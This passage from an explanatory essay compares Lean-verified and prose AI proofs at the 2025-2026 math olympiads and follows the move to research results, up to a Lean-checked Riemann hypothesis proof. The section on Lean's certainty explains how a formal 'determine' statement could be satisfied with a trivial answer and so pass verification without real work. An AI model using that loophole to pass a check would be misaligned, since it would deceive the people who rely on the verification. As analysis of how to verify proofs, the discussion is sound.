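Epoch AI also read the informal proofs and found that the five solved problems had required no new capability. On Problem 3, the highest-rated of the five, the informal systems followed essentially the same route as human solvers. That route starts by substituting particular values into the problem's condition, which is that $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. Setting $b = a$ shows that $f(a)$ divides $a^a$. Trying primes leads to two cases: either $f(n) = n$ for every $n$, or $f(p) = 1$ for every odd prime $p$. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime $p$ divides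 some $f(n)$. Setting $a = n$ and $b = p$ then shows that $p$ divides $p^n - 1$, which is impossible. So $f(n)$ is always a power of 2, and a further argument shows that it is at most $4n$. The last step is to construct a function that reaches this limit.

Public models were not far behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5 in the best of its four runs on each problem. Davis and Marcus added in a late note that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had used a multi-step procedure to get the same model to solve all five problems, although two required problem-specific hints.

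Marcus, crediting Neel Nanda, observed that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly better than Google DeepMind's 2024 system. The difference was seven points, the value of one problem. In June, Ralph Furman had written in Jiang's thread that the 2024 result was "morally" a gold, because a student who solved those four problems would surely have picked up a point on the other two. Joseph Myers disagreed because partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get.

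Epoch AI's argument is convincing about how hard a problem the systems could solve, but it does less to settle which method is better. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, and *Seed-Prover* warned that the scale may not match the difficulty of a proof in Lean. The trouble ByteDance's system had with Problem 1 supports this. Epoch AI also conceded that the prose systems had made a real gain in reliability on tasks where people can recognize a correct answer but no program can check one automatically.

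### The three disputed questions

It is unclear how much certainty the Lean check added, though Harmonic regarded it as the decisive advantage. IMO coordinators had also accepted all five of Google DeepMind's prose proofs, and a Lean proof still depends on the problem having been translated faithfully into Lean.

Seed-Prover needed days for problems that Gemini solved within the students' time limit, but it is unclear whether formal systems will stay this slow. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given little weight to AlphaProof's similar running times, arguing that engineers can usually speed up a method once it works. However, some of the delay may come from Lean itself. ByteDance's researchers found that several problems from American school contests were fairly straightforward in prose but very hard in Lean, for example because counting the roots of an equation took so much formal work.

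Mathematicians disagreed about whether success without Lean would carry over to research. Junehyuk Jung, a Brown University mathematician who worked on Google DeepMind's entry, thought that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems, according to South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold*. Kevin Buzzard considered it entirely unclear whether the methods would scale that far. He recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and being in no position to help the research mathematicians there. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Myers noted that in research the exact statement of a lemma often isn't settled in advance, and may change along with the larger argument until the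 mathematician has a version that is both provable and useful.

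## The points in dispute, tested on the proofs and on later results

### How much certainty the Lean check added

Emily Riehl gave the basic case for formal proof in Scientific American: a reader who trusts Lean needs to understand only the statement of the theorem. Problem 3 illustrates how much can depend on that statement. The official text calls a function $f$ "bonza" if $f(a)$ always divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$, and asks contestants to "determine the smallest real constant $c$" for which $f(n) \le cn$ holds for every bonza function and every $n$. A slightly simplified Lean version would be:

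```
theorem problem3 : IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n, f n ≤ c * n} 4
```

The set in braces contains every constant that works. `IsLeast` means that 4 belongs to this set and that nothing in the set is smaller. Proving the first part requires an upper bound on all bonza functions, but one example is enough for the second. The function $f$ with $f(n) = 1$ for odd $n$, $f(4) = 16$, and $f(n) = 2$ for every other even $n$ is bonza, and since $f(4) = 4 \times 4$, no constant below 4 can work.

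The Lean version already contains the 4, so nothing in it corresponds to the word "determine". If the statement left a blank instead, a system could fill it with an expression meaning "the greatest lower bound of this set", which is correct but doesn't give its value. The system would then have to prove only that some constant works, perhaps 1,000, plus a few routine facts about real numbers, without ever finding the 4 or a function that reaches it.

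The same trick would remove nearly all the difficulty of Problem 6. Harmonic's Lean version, which Tudor Achim posted in Meiburg's thread, calls for the least number of tiles and leaves the answer blank. If a system filled the blank with "the least number of tiles", it would need only one valid arrangement, because every nonempty set of whole numbers has a least member. The obvious arrangement with 4,048 tiles would do.

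So a person still has to judge whether the answer is real. Myers (2025) noted before the contest that formal entries were easier to mark than prose, apart from this issue with "determine" problems. Harmonic and ByteDance avoided the loophole by having a separate system supply the value before the prover started.

Each company also wrote its own formal statements of the problems, which could differ. Joseph Myers's version of Problem 1 uses actual lines in the plane, and Ralph Furman wondered in Myers's thread whether a version in whole numbers would be easier to prove. People also had to check the published files. Bhavik Mehta, a Lean user, found that the theorem statements in Harmonic's problem files did not match those in its solution files, and that the standard build command for the published code checked none of the solutions. Neither finding meant that a proof was wrong, and Martin Dvořák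 had built everything successfully on his own computer.

Problem 2 did not go through Lean. In the forum thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng 2025), Wang Jingting explained that a geometry engine like AlphaGeometry establishes that a result holds if the points lie as they do in the diagram the engine has computed. An argument about angles can depend on whether two points are on the same side of a line, and the engine takes this from the diagram without proving it. Myers therefore counts such solutions as informal. Kevin Buzzard likewise credits Google DeepMind's 2024 entry with three problems in Lean, not four.

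### The dispute over native_decide

Some of Harmonic's Lean proofs also relied on more than the kernel. The command native_decide compiles a calculation into a program, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom, so a bug in the compiler could let a false claim through. Dvořák noticed that Harmonic's proof of Problem 3 and both of its proofs of Problem 4 depended on that axiom.

Alex Meiburg, writing for Harmonic, counted the uses of the command. The only one in the proof of Problem 3 checks that 8 is 2 cubed. The 8 presumably comes from $3^2 - 1$, since the usual proof that $f(n)$ is at most $4n$ uses the powers of 2 that divide $3^n - 1$. The kernel cannot do even this small calculation, because Lean's library defines the exponent through a form of recursion that the kernel cannot unfold. The first proof of Problem 4 uses the command four times, including once to confirm that the set {1,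 2, 3} has at least three elements. The second uses it eleven times, for exponents and a factorization.

The disagreement was about what to call the proofs, not about facts such as 8 being 2 cubed. Myers argued that if a person has to review a proof, it has the status of an informal solution. Kim Morrison had already reviewed the calculations in the proofs and found every use correct. But two of the calculations produced errors when run on their own, and the proofs relied on the default values that Lean returns in such cases. Morrison called this "True, but ... not reassuring". Myers and Mehta traced the errors partly to Harmonic's formal statement of Problem 4, which picks entries out of a list with an operation that returns a default value if the entry doesn't exist. Myers's version had avoided that operation.

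Achim defended native_decide as a very powerful tool. He said Harmonic rarely found correctness problems with it, reported them when it did, and could switch it off with little loss of performance. Harmonic could therefore easily avoid the objection in future proofs, but it still applies to those from 2025. By Myers's standard, Lean had formally verified only two of Harmonic's five solutions, those to Problems 1 and 5. OpenAI's August 2026 Lean proofs of ten research results did not use native_decide, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

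OpenAI's prose proofs were hard to read, but they might not have lost points for it. One contributor to the discussion *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* read the informal solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks of seven. OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 spent a long time "talking its way around in circles", but it contained a valid proof. On Problem 1, OpenAI's model took the route most people would take, while Google DeepMind's took a less intuitive one.

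The Lean proofs were hardly easier to read. Justin Asher measured Harmonic's proof of Problem 1 at 96,000 characters, about twice as long as the longest olympiad solution that people had contributed to Lean's archive. Myers still found Harmonic's proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's from the year before. For proofs of olympiad length, Lean saved the markers some hours of work, but they still had to check the statements, the answers and a few calculations.

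### Whether Lean stayed slow

ByteDance's prover became much faster within five months. In December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 took nine hours to prove 11 of the 12 problems on that year's Putnam, a six-hour North American contest for undergraduates. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the start-up's AxiomProver received the same problems from an official proctor as each part began and solved all 12 in Lean, eight within the exam time and the other four over the following days. Even the first problem, A1, took AxiomProver 110 minutes, and the proof was 652 lines long.

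Seed-Prover 1.5 still needed 16.5 hours for Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad, the problem that had cost ByteDance a gold-medal score. Myers pointed out in Zheng's thread that three of its five solutions to that year's problems had each taken longer than the 4.5 hours students have for a whole paper. He thought some kinds of combinatorics might be especially difficult in Lean. Zheng Yuan, who answered questions about the system, partly blamed the training data, because good combinatorics problems are hard to produce in quantity and easy to mistranslate. He also thought Lean's library lacked some of the necessary tools.

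Over the same period, developers of prose systems found that they could use language models instead of Lean to check proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that needs only public models and careful prompts. The model writes a solution and then gets a second allowance of computation to improve it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up the first. The same model, prompted to grade strictly, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, then revises the solution. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

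With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six 2025 problems. When MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions and pick the best, they scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent respectively. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems. This is less of a concern in MathArena's later test of the procedure on a new contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7 to 94.5 percent.

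DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, made this kind of checking part of training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three components: a generator that writes proofs, a verifier that criticizes them, and a meta-verifier that checks whether the criticisms are sound. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

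Moshkov and colleagues, at the chipmaker Nvidia, built on that design and published the model weights, the training data and the code. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, they disclosed how they rewarded a model for prose proofs. Other language models judge the proofs. More than half of the examples in the first stage of training teach the model to judge proofs rather than write them.

Nvidia entered the 2026 olympiad with three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, which worked only in prose. In the first round they wrote 384 proofs for each problem, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were perfect. Otherwise it revised the best 16 proofs using the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. A final panel chose which proof to submit.

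Official graders gave the entry 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The four full-mark proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. But the full run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, and using that much computation is much like using the time-acceleration machine in Tao's thought experiment.

The model judges were least reliable on the hardest problems. At the deadline they gave the entry about 32 points, and the overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. A separate jury of models made the same mistake when it graded the proofs afterwards. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model judges tend to miss the same errors. Lean would not have accepted either incomplete proof, so it kept its advantage on this point.

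### The perfect scores of 2026

Two other companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social network RedNote), reported full marks at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 contestants got a perfect score. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies had to submit answers within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had taken the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that the organizers graded the solutions. These conditions were closer to those of a proper contest than the 2025 arrangements were.

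Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI, and announced that all four had scored 42. Those scores are unofficial, but the olympiad had become too easy to distinguish between the leading systems, whether they worked in prose or in Lean.

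### From olympiad problems to research

Junehyuk Jung forecast that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems, and he was about right. The Brief (2026) summarizes a May 2026 paper on an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

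Systems that write proofs in prose also moved into research. Moshkov and colleagues cite Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that generates, verifies and revises proofs of research-level problems. A month after the Lean agent's results, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on unseen research-level problems, worse than top mathematicians. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level.

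For several of the larger results that followed, the companies published both prose and Lean proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. They filled 249 pages, and each came with a Lean proof. For its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the company released a write-up, a paper and a Lean version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

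In Anthropic's account of one result, on the Riemann zeta function, its language model Claude had the result before it had a formal proof. Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, again with Lean versions. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant can be computed with relatively few additions and multiplications. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, but the theorem establishes that it has no comparably short calculation. The Lean versions do not show whether the models first found the argument in prose, as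 Claude had with the zeta function.

It does show how quickly one obstacle to formalization had shrunk. Two months earlier, on his blog Computational Complexity (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had discussed the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. He suspected that the factor was very large in his field, which would explain why people had formalized so few of its theorems. Asher had guessed in 2025 that a model able to solve a hard conjecture could also formalize the proof, and these releases support his guess.

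A Lean formalization also changes how experts receive a proof. An OpenAI model answered a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean formalization, but he expected to need some time to digest it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Buzzard and Daniel Litt both said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in sight. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had made with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note but no paper.

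Written versions existed, but Alpöge explained that they ran to more than 250,000 pages. No group of referees could read that much, so the check that had been a convenience at the olympiad was now indispensable. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates how the Lean community went about it. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof:

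- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first three correspond to doubts that Lean users had raised about Harmonic's olympiad files. The Riemann proof had a firmer starting point, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified within a day that the code proves that statement. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge's release also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, but the certification Torres describes is for the original.

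On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a human-written prose proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Language models can thus help find faults in a long prose proof, but Nvidia's experience at the olympiad is a reason not to conclude that a proof is sound when they find none.

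Certifying the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes wrote on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. Tao placed the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years.
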